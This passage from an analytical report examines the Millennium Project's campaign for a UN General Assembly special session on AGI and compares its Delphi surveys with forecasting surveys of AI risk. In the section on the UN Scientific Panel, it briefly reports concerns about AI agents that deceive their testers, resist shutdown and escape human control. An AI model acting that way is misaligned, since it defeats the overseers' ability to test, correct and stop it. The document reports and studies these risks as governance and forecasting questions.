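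The campaign had its first success seven weeks later in Seoul, at a meeting of the Council of Presidents. Glenn (2024), in *Mini Trip Report Korea*, writes that the Council invited him to speak about the UN's role in the transition to AGI. In its Seoul Declaration, the Council then called for a panel of AGI experts to advise the Assembly. The former presidents were also concerned about Gaza and Lebanon, which are the subject of the headline of The Peninsula's *UNCPGA expresses concern over increasing global conflicts* (2024), a Qatari news report on the meeting.

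Han Seung-soo, the Council's chairman and a former prime minister of South Korea, appointed nine people to the AGI Panel. Glenn chaired it. The other members were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn, Lan Xue of China, Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea, Renan Araujo of Brazil, José Villalobos of Costa Rica and Mariana Todorova, who chairs the Project's Bulgarian Node. Bengio, Russell and Tallinn had appeared in Phase 1 of the Project's study, so at least five of the nine already had some connection with the Project.

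Bengio and Russell gave the Panel scientific weight, but the Council had settled part of the answer in advance. The Council's instructions, reproduced on David Wood's blog, dw2, required the members to concentrate on AGI instead of present-day AI and to "stress the urgency" of dealing with it. The members probably believed the matter was urgent anyway, but that conclusion can't be read as the finding of an open inquiry.

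The Panel had an interim report ready when the Council next met, in Bratislava on 8 and 9 April 2025. The 14 former presidents who attended, a record number, welcomed the report in the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly's *Bratislava Declaration* (2025) and asked the Panel to finish it soon. Han was then to send the finished report to the Assembly's President "for consideration and further action". The declaration has a single paragraph on AGI, after much longer passages on Gaza, Ukraine and the choice of the next Secretary-General.

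The former presidents did not endorse the Panel's individual recommendations or ask for a special session on AGI. The absence of a request for an AGI session is more noticeable because they did support a special session on the UN's 80th anniversary.

The final report came out on 28 May. The Millennium Project announced in *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) that Yang had formally received the report and that the Project expected official UN briefings "in the coming months".

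### What the Council of Presidents can and cannot do

The Millennium Project's *Glenn speaking at the Council of Presidents of the UNGA* (2025) describes the Council as a forum of the current President of the General Assembly and all living former Presidents. Wood dates the Council to 1992, but Slovakia's foreign minister, in TASR's *Council of Presidents of UN General Assembly Adopts Bratislava Declaration* (2025), said that it began to form in 1996. Its members revived it in October 2022 and met seven times over the next two and a half years.

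The Council is not an organ of the UN. It cannot vote in the Assembly, propose resolutions there or give orders to UN staff. In April 2025 it was still hoping for permanent observer status, which would let it follow the Assembly's work from inside but not vote. The Council has less power than Britain's House of Lords, to which Wood compares it, because the Lords can amend and delay legislation.

The Council does have access to the people who run the Assembly. Its members are former Presidents of the Assembly, and the current President comes to their meetings. Yang (2024) addressed them at South Korea's mission in New York less than two weeks after the Project had sent him its open letter (*PGA Remarks at Special UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly*). He also gave the keynote speech in Bratislava.

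The Council depends on friendly governments for access to official channels. Slovakia sent the Bratislava Declaration to the Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it, so it now has an Assembly document number, A/79/885. The number means only that the UN distributed the text at a member's request, not that the Assembly agreed with any of it. Slovakia circulated only the declaration, without the AGI Panel's report, which was still unfinished.

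### How "the United Nations" came to warn about AGI

Some news outlets missed these distinctions. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* opens by saying that the United Nations "has warned about" human-level AI. Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* says the United Nations issued "a cautionary statement". Both articles later name the Council of Presidents, but neither makes clear that it does not speak for the United Nations.

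The panel was easy to mistake for a UN body because the Council's name includes "United Nations" and "High-Level Expert Panel" resembles the title of the Secretary-General's own High-level Advisory Body on AI. The Project also encouraged the confusion. The Millennium Project (2025) called Todorova a member of the "UN High-Level AGI Expert Panel", and its *Open Letter calling for an urgent UN Special Session on AGI* (2026) referred to "existing UN-level reports on AGI governance". Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), an opinion piece that supports the campaign, more accurately calls the Council a nonprofit.

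A warning from the United Nations would suggest that governments, or at least the UN's own staff, had examined the question and agreed. But nine experts wrote this report at the request of retired officials. Even the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up, has to tell readers that its findings do not represent the views of the United Nations.

The size of the press response is hard to judge. The Project lists five featured articles about the report on its website, and at least three are by people close to the Project: Wood, communications director Mara Di Berardo, and a co-chair of the Argentine Node. The network helped more with translation. Members of the Argentine, Dutch and French Nodes provided translations, and by November 2025 the report was available in nine languages.

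### The briefing that never seemed to arrive

Glenn returned to the UN in September 2025, when world leaders gathered for the opening of the Assembly. He and Todorova met the Council and argued for a special session, then had dinner with its members and the Assembly's new President, Annalena Baerbock. The Project reported that the Council adopted another declaration mentioning AGI, and that the week's talks had prepared the way for an informal group of countries to lead on AGI.

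In *Mini Trip Report*, Glenn (2025) claims "substantial increases" in awareness of AGI, but he offers no measure of this and mostly lists meetings. He writes that conversation at a dinner covered AGI and the idea that the UN's new Scientific Panel should have a working group on it. He also writes that arrangements were under way to brief UN members on the AGI Panel's report, a briefing the Project had expected in May.

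Six months later the campaign was still asking for a special session. On 16 March 2026 the Club of Rome, an association best known for its 1972 report on the limits to economic growth, published an open letter to Baerbock, the Secretary-General, his technology envoy and the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel. The signatories asked for the session, an AGI working group on the Scientific Panel, a briefing for member states and the "immediate distribution" of the AGI Panel's report to those states. Since they were still asking for the last two, it seems that neither Yang's office nor Baerbock's had briefed member states or sent them the report in the ten months since Yang received it.

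The letter has 43 signatures, compared with 230 in 2024. Many of the signatories belong to the Club or its national associations, and others are well-known writers on sustainability, such as the economist Kate Raworth. Glenn and two of his colleagues at the Project also signed, but Bengio and Russell did not. Bengio had an obvious reason not to sign, since he had become a co-chair of the Scientific Panel and was one of the people the Club was writing to.

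The signatories also argued that the UN could not wait for the Scientific Panel, which would need "a full year" to produce its first results. Glenn repeated the point in the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026). But the panel published a preliminary report three and a half months later.

### Who can call a special session?

Under Article 20 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General calls a special session when the Security Council or a majority of member states (97 of 193) requests one. The President of the Assembly cannot call a session alone, although the signatories of the 2024 letter asked Yang to do so. The Secretary-General, whom the Club of Rome added to the list, cannot call one without a request either.

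Under the General Assembly's rules of procedure, any one member can ask the Secretary-General for a special session. The Secretary-General must then inform the other members and ask whether they agree. If a majority agrees within 30 days, the session goes ahead. A single sympathetic government could therefore put the question to the whole membership, though winning a majority would be much harder.

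No government is known to have made such a request. The campaign does have government contacts: South Korea and Slovakia have hosted the Council of Presidents, and Canada, India and Singapore helped to sponsor a meeting on AI safety where Glenn spoke in September 2025. But in May 2026 Glenn still listed a request from member states as an idea for discussion, which is good evidence that none had been made by then, and none has become public since.

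The process can be slow even with strong support. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members, proposed a special session on COVID-19 in May 2020, and the Assembly held it that December. In its press release, the Club of Rome calls for an "emergency" session, which is a different procedure. The Assembly can meet in emergency special session within 24 hours when disagreement among the permanent members has stopped the Security Council from acting on a threat to peace. The Security Council has not deadlocked over AGI, and the letter's signatories asked only for an ordinary special session.

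The most promising source of 97 votes is the Group of 77, now an alliance of 134 developing countries. According to the UN's summary, the group's August 2025 statement on AI was about fair access to the technology, help in building expertise and a real part in making the rules. A campaign about losing control of AGI does not obviously offer these governments what they want. The AGI Panel promised to share the benefits of AGI fairly, but the Club of Rome's signatories gave far more space to existential risk. The campaign is also poorly placed to find allies in Africa, because the AGI Panel had no African member and the Project's Delphi had very few participants from the continent.

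In 2025 Wood, who was pessimistic about the Assembly, rightly advised supporters to lobby their own countries' foreign ministries, which decide what their diplomats ask for. The Project similarly invited readers to circulate the report within their ministries. Writing to presidents of the Assembly may win publicity, but it cannot replace lobbying ministries.

### What the UN set up instead

The UN's own programme on AI comes from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that governments adopted in September 2024. In it, they committed to creating a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly agreed on the terms for both almost a year later, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Scientific Panel's experts assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI.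 The Global Dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss policy and seek agreement.

The Assembly adopted this resolution by consensus. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. It could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution too but chose not to. By February 2026 its position had hardened. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the 40 experts, and mentions an objection that the panel's mandate was overreach. Newsday (2026) reported that the Assembly approved the experts overwhelmingly despite strong American objections.

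This is discouraging for the campaign, because the Scientific Panel has a very limited role. It makes no recommendations, and the Assembly has barred it from considering military AI. A government that objects to such a panel is unlikely to accept an agency that inspects its companies. The United States has no veto over a special session, but it hosts about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. A convention that it refused to join would not cover most of what the campaign wants to regulate.

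The Global Dialogue is milder still. Baerbock launched it in New York on 25 September 2025 (*Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, 2025). The General Assembly decided to hold the first two meetings alongside existing UN conferences, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, according to the decision reprinted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Geneva meeting took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, dates the next one to May 2027.

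When the Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report on 1 July, a journalist from Al Jazeera asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new AI models before their release. Such a body would be close to what the AGI Panel proposes. Bengio replied, in the recording by UN Transcripts, that recommendations would politicise the Scientific Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that policy was a matter for the governments meeting in Geneva.

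Their answer also shows a problem with the Club of Rome's request. The signatories wanted the Scientific Panel to have a working group on the *governance* of AGI. Such a group could have described existing rules and their effects, but it could not have proposed a convention or an agency. To get either, the campaign has to persuade governments.

### Does the Scientific Panel avoid the subject of losing control?

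Glenn quoted a longer statement by Bengio to the Council of Presidents in May 2026, which included the complaint that the Scientific Panel has no AGI working group. Bengio said that one group does look at misalignment and related dangers to safety and security. But he said the members worry much more about present harms, inequality, human rights and the concentration of power, and resist whatever seems more hypothetical. He expected the report to mention deception by AI systems, "but not the loss of control plausible consequence". He said the resistance came both from members with ties to industry and from "ordinary academics".

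The lack of an AGI working group is easy to confirm. In UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine-made transcript of a meeting on 19 June, Bengio lists the Scientific Panel's seven working groups:

- the science of AI and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
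- culture, individual wellbeing and the safety of children
- management, governance and reliability

The members had chosen these themes together. None of the groups is about AGI.

His prediction about loss of control turned out to be wrong. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) mentions it several times. The report links deception to loss-of-control scenarios in its section on measurement, and lists loss of control first in its section on AI agents. According to that section, the risk grows significantly as systems gain more freedom to act, and present methods of oversight cannot adequately manage it. The report adds that AI's growing role in AI research increases the danger, because people would find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them. At the launch, Ressa made "control is not guaranteed" one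 of her three headlines.

The dates may explain the difference. Ressa said on 1 July that the experts had written the report in about a month and a half, so they would have started around mid-May. Bengio was probably describing a plan or an early draft. He or others may then have changed their colleagues' minds, but nobody has published an account of the drafting.

What Maria Ressa told the Assembly in June partly supports his description of the resistance. She said that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", and that the most disputed findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also said the members had felt the influence of governments and of a research field that depends heavily on industry money.

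The experts hardly mention AGI. They use the term in a passage on how the meaning of "artificial intelligence" has changed over time, and they do not assess when AGI might arrive. They next plan to publish briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, but they leave room for other subjects.

The campaign makes too much of the missing word. Glenn fears agents that deceive their testers, resist shutdown and help to build their successors, and the Scientific Panel discusses all three behaviours without using the word. The AGI Panel also warned that humanity might never regain reliable oversight. The Scientific Panel writes about losing control of "one or more AI agents", and it mentions catastrophic outcomes and mistakes that people cannot always reverse, but it does not examine how a local failure could become permanent. That gap is more important than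 the missing word, and a working group on AGI could have filled it without recommending any policy, which is the best argument for having one.

### The next steps that Glenn proposed

Glenn ended his slides for the Council with six items for discussion.

| Proposal, May 2026 | Publicly known result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More letters from the Club of Rome | No second letter on AGI |
| A request by member states for a special session | None |
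| An AGI working group on the UN Scientific Panel | None among the seven groups that Bengio listed in June |
| A draft UN treaty on AI and AGI, from the Future of Life Institute | In preparation in May, with no published text |
| A draft UN resolution for a "Committee of the Willing" to produce a feasibility study for an agency | No published draft or sponsor |
| An Inter-Parliamentary Union committee to write model licensing laws for AGI | None |

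Diplomats often discuss a draft for months before they publish anything, so some of these items may be further along than the table shows. But the Project usually reports its UN meetings within days or weeks, and it would have good reason to announce that a government had agreed to sponsor a resolution.

The campaign has also lowered one of its aims. In 2024 it wanted the committee of the willing to draft a convention. By 2026 it wanted the committee to produce a feasibility study instead, as the AGI Panel had recommended. The change was sensible, but after nearly two years the campaign still had no public sponsor.

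### How much influence has the campaign had?

The Project can barely pay its own costs, but it has had access to the United Nations that few groups of its size get. Glenn has spoken to the Council of Presidents repeatedly and dined with a serving President of the General Assembly. He also recruited Bengio to the AGI Panel more than a year before the UN appointed Bengio to its own panel.

Signs that the office-holders took up the subject are much harder to find. When Baerbock opened the Assembly's meeting on the Scientific Panel in June 2026, nine months after the dinner, she spoke about disinformation, deepfakes, hate speech and chatbots that had reportedly encouraged teenagers towards suicide. She did not mention AGI or loss of control. Secretary-General António Guterres did not mention AGI either at the launch of the preliminary report. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs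 of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) quotes him telling governments "Do not wait", but he was talking about shared rules for AI in general. He also promised proposals to help countries build their own capacity.

The campaign can cite official-looking texts, but the Council of Presidents, not the General Assembly, adopted them. The Club of Rome's signatories complained that the Scientific Panel's terms of reference "do not reflect the urgency of addressing AGI".

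Glenn's influence on the Council itself is fairly clear. The Council invited him to speak about AGI, adopted a definition very close to the Project's, called for a panel and let him chair it. The former presidents might have discussed AI without him, but they probably would not have singled out AGI in the same terms.

The campaign cannot have caused the creation of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Governments agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact, less than two weeks after the Project's first open letter and before the AGI Panel existed. They had been negotiating the Compact for months, and the Secretary-General's advisory body had already recommended both. There is also no sign that the campaign led to the preliminary report's passages on loss of control. Bengio is a more likely source. He was warning about the subject long before he joined the AGI Panel, and he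 also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate scientific review that the experts cite on alignment.

Any goodwill Glenn has built with office-holders will not last long, because a President of the Assembly serves for only one year. BTA's *UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that the Assembly elected Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, on 2 June to succeed Baerbock. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Rahman's country belongs to the Group of 77, so he may be useful to approach, but he will probably want to know what a special session on AGI would do for developing countries.

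## How do its expert surveys compare with those of existential-risk researchers?

In its 2023 Delphi, the Millennium Project asked people what the world should do about AGI. Existential-risk researchers have mostly asked what will happen, when, and how likely it is. Researchers can eventually check a forecast against events, but they have no such way to check whether a licensing rule deserved a rating of 9 rather than 7. The two kinds of survey also need different panels, since someone who can judge the pace of AI research may know little about treaties.

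### The authors of AI papers

In October 2023, a month before the Delphi opened, a Berkeley research group called AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. The group wrote to everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered. The invitation described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be more likely to reply than others. The group offered everyone a $50 reward because a pilot had shown that it raised the response rate.

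The researchers asked for probabilities and dates, and randomly varied the wording between respondents. One group gave a median 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group gave a median 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. One cause can't be more likely to produce an outcome than all causes together, so the gap must come from the wording or from chance differences between the groups. The medians are therefore poor measurements of the risk. The answers do show that worry about extinction goes well beyond a few campaigners, since between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put at least a 10% chance on an outcome that bad.

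Wording affected the dates even more. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. The Project gave all its participants the same wording, so nobody can tell how much the wording affected its percentages.

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and have no known skill in forecasting. At least one of the respondents' forecasts already looks far too cautious. In 2023 their combined answers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (the prize is unrelated to the Millennium Project), within 27 years. A proof produced with AI settled one of the prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, about three years later, in November 2026.

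### Tournaments and scoring rules

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get forecasts that it could check. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts about world events) and 89 experts took part over four months. Participants discussed the questions in four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and reasons that helped others to forecast better. The tournament was closer to a Delphi than a one-off survey is, because participants saw each other's arguments and could change their minds.

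To reward accuracy, organisers need a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

One of the tournament's questions was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to that outcome.

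| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score, since it happened | Score if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Experts | 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Someone guessing | 50% | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 10% or 50%, it rises to 0.25. Someone who believes p and reports q has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q = p. A rule that used the absolute difference instead of its square would not be proper, because she would do best by reporting 0%.

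However, no scoring rule can settle a question about extinction. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If people survive, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, and the first forecaster wins even if the risk really was 10%. If people die out, nobody is left to score the forecasts. Forecasters can therefore be rewarded only if extinction doesn't happen, and in that case 0% gets the best score, so a rule that normally rewards honest forecasts would reward people for denying the risk.

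The organisers looked for indirect evidence by checking whether people who forecast well over a few years held a particular view of long-term risk. They now know the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions and have found no such link, with all the correlations close to zero. In their review of ways to estimate existential hazards, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) had already pointed out that there was no obvious way to tell how success with short-term forecasts relates to success with long-term ones.

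The 38 outcomes are still informative about shorter horizons. Across four questions on AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Over all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and the group's median did not clearly beat it. This is a point in favour of the fitted curves in the State of the Future Index, which also did best on slow, steady trends.

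### A panel that answers every month

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, addresses several weaknesses of earlier surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists who answer new questions roughly once a month. The researchers found most of these experts through lists, such as those of highly cited authors and the staff of particular think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes under proper scoring rules. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey and writes down reasons, which the Project also collects.

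In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, defines AGI much more strictly than the Project does. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

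Multiplying the figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. These results are approximate because, as Beard and colleagues note, combining two medians can give a different result from asking the combined question directly. In 2024 the Project wrote that many experts thought AGI possible in three to five years. The Project used a different definition, so the two statements don't contradict each other, but the Institute's answer is much more useful because it includes a definition, a probability and a range.

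The Institute can also follow the same people over time. Panelists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale when they joined and again nine months later. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, but they can't be due to different people answering.

The panel's questions have wording problems too. In the AGI question, panelists are strictly forecasting what the panel itself will say, which makes the forecasts possible to score but harder to interpret. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its report after readers found an error in how it had presented another question of this type. In that first survey, panelists also had to divide 100% among three scenarios for AI progress. Anyone who thought none of them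 fitted had no way to record that view, much like the Delphi participants who wanted no new UN agency.

The panelists may still be too cautious about AI. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The tournament participants made the same kind of error. The software result doesn't show that 2050 is too late for AGI, since the definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation and the test covers only software.

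The Forecasting Research Institute's next survey covered disasters short of human extinction, for which forecasts could still be scored afterward. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050.

### Two surveys about what should be done

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is the closest counterpart to the Project's Delphi. It asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies that build AGI should do, and it contains no forecasts. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, chose sectors first, then organisations, then people. They invited 92 experts in April 2023, and 51 (55.4%) replied. About half the respondents worked at AGI companies.

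Respondents rated each practice from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly with each practice. The figure was 98% for seven practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessments before release and independent audits of models. Respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of all ratings.

The two panels seem to have been about equally enthusiastic, though their scales aren't equivalent. In the 2023 survey, more than half of the respondents *strongly* agreed with 56% of the practices. In the Delphi, more than half of the raters gave a 9 or 10 to 21 of the 41 requirements, or 51%. This comparison is fairer than setting the 98% against the 75% for the Project's most popular requirement, an off-switch that an AGI cannot disable. The 98% includes people who agreed "somewhat", while The Millennium Project counted only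 ratings of 9 or 10.

They also shared some doubts. Respondents to the 2023 survey rated risk assessments before release 1.9 on average, but rated notifying a government only 0.9 and notifying other AGI companies 0.4. The Delphi panel similarly preferred limits on the AGI itself to licences and inspections. In the 2023 survey, company staff rated notifying governments 0.5 on average, while academics rated it 1.5. The groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant, but it suggests what the Project may have missed by having no participants from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

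Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. People can easily support an audit before anyone has said who would conduct it or what would happen to a company that failed. Some of the Project's items were more specific, such as UN software inside every AGI, which gave people something definite to reject. The Project also printed participants' comments, while Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why people answered as they did. However, they registered their analysis plan in advance and published the full spread of answers to every statement. The Project published that spread only for its five governance models.

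| Study | Who answered | How the organisers found them | Share who replied | Can anyone score the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI authors | Everyone they could reach who had published at six venues | 15% | Some of the dates |
| Persuasion tournament | 89 experts, 80 superforecasters | Expertise in a relevant risk, or a forecasting record | No figure | 38 of 172 questions so far |
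| Murphy and colleagues | 339 experts, plus two comparison groups | Lists of leading people in four fields, plus recommendations | About 7% of the names on the lists | Mostly |
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 experts | The researchers' own list of 92 | 55% | No |
| The Millennium Project | 229 people | Invitations through Nodes and a public web post | Unknown | No |

### The people who did not answer

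Müller and Bostrom told leading researchers invited to the early survey of AI experts reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that the results would reflect the field's views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". No survey of this kind has come close to that level of participation.

In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes, but 85% of invitees did not respond. The share among all invitees would be about 6% if none of the nonrespondents agreed and about 91% if all of them did, and the response rate alone can't narrow that range. Neither extreme is believable, though, and Grace and colleagues looked for signs of response bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

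The same calculation gives a much stronger result for the 2023 governance survey. If 50 of the 51 respondents supported independent audits, they made up 54% of the 92 people invited, a majority even if every non-respondent was opposed. The survey's weakness is its invitation list, which Schuett and colleagues acknowledge probably favoured experts they already knew. Nobody can do the calculation for the Delphi, because the Project doesn't know how many people saw its invitation.

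Murphy and colleagues have the best evidence on who chooses to take part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has supported much of the research on existential risk, made up 14% of those invited to the panel but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. When the researchers gave less weight to the first group and more to the second, the main results hardly changed. This is reassuring, but weighting corrects only for measured differences, and the data don't show whether an economist ignored the invitation because the subject seemed silly or because they were busy.

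The Project's panel probably leans instead towards people who believe in foresight and international institutions. Funding on both sides deserves the same attention. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the first phase of the Project's study, and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, supported the monthly panel.

### What counts as an expert?

The Project's geographical reach is an advantage. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A panel drawn mostly from one continent could miss such differences. About two-thirds of the first respondents to the monthly panel lived in North America, compared with 22% of the Delphi participants who gave a region.

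The case for including many professions is less clear. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Diplomats and lawyers might still disagree with engineers about which rules could work, even if they agree about how fast AI will improve. Nobody has a track record in governing AGI, so survey organizers can't identify the best judges of it in advance.

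Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that estimated the likelihood of catastrophes. Of these, 45% relied at least partly on personal opinion, including all the sources on AI. Beard and colleagues also rated the methods informally on four criteria.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
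| Average of a survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Average weighted by track record | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured methods, including Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

The field's own reviewers wanted existential-risk researchers to use Delphi more, especially for AI, where they found mostly unstructured surveys. They therefore preferred the Project's general method to the one AI Impacts uses, although they singled out an earlier survey by Grace and others for its care. Their preference only partly applies to the Project's Delphi, because they were rating ways to estimate probabilities and that Delphi didn't ask for any. The persuasion tournament two years later came closer to what they had in mind.

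Their review also includes a case that shows a limit of questionnaires. David Manheim interviewed specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, and many of them disputed that this could happen. He asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then had them work out what such a disease would be like. In the end only one still ruled it out. An interviewer who argues with experts may lead them, but if Manheim hadn't argued, he would have recorded their first reactions as considered judgments.

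In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Baum (2020) replied to the review that better estimates would need large investments and that analysis should help people make decisions. The Project does well by the second standard. A legislator can use its list of 41 possible requirements, and the objections to them, to decide which law to pass, but a median extinction risk of 5% doesn't help with that choice.

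### Newer surveys on international governance

Delphi studies of AI have become more common. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 studies conducted between 2014 and 2024, on subjects such as health care, manufacturing and general capabilities. Surveys about international governance are rarer.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, has run one of the largest such surveys, asking foreign policy experts how AI would affect the world order by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that almost all of them agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with AI. According to CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70% thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and 53% thought that a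 conflict between the United States and China would fragment it. The result on treaties offers the Project's campaign only limited support, because a binding treaty would make governance more coherent almost by definition, and the result doesn't show how likely governments are to sign one.

In *Forecasting AI Futures*, on the website Metaculus, forecasters gave a 16% chance that by 2030 the United States and China would both be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, and a 25% chance by 2035. Few people contributed, and they may know little about diplomacy, but in 2030 anyone will be able to check the first forecast against what happened.

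The largest gap is still the views of Chinese experts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China what the risks are and how best to address each one. It predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority, but perhaps some unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries. The Project has contacts in China that an American university might lack, though half of the Chinese contributors to its first phase would speak only anonymously.

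## How do its scenarios and priorities compare with those of existential-risk researchers?

The Millennium Project used ratings earlier in its AGI study and scenarios in the last phase. *Future AI–AGI*, the 169-page report it released in August 2026, contains five scenarios of how AGI governance could unfold by 2035. Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, José Cordeiro and Jerome Glenn wrote them, apparently one each. The Project wanted the set to range "from failure to success".

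### How the Project wrote Phase 3

Glenn's 2021 plan was much more elaborate and included a second Delphi to test the scenarios. In July 2024 The Millennium Project (2024) instead announced initial drafts by the five authors. Its publication page later described the drafts as "currently in peer review", but the organization didn't name the reviewers or say what they were checking. It has not announced a Delphi on the drafts.

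The Project had consulted more widely for its Covid-19 scenarios. *Millennium Project Newsletter 7.0* reports that more than 250 doctors, relief staff, economists and futurists contributed to five real-time Delphi studies on the best, worst and most likely conditions by January 2022. Three authors then wrote one scenario each. The AGI scenario authors could draw on Phases 1 and 2, but the Phase 2 panel had rated rules and institutions, not forecast events, so it gave them little help in deciding what would happen and when.

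All five authors already had ties to the Project. Four hold posts in the network, and Goertzel contributed more answers to Phase 1 than anyone else. They don't all agree on how AI should be developed. Wood wants the world to pause work on self-improving AI, while Goertzel argued for faster, decentralised development in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira (Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*).

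### The futures they describe

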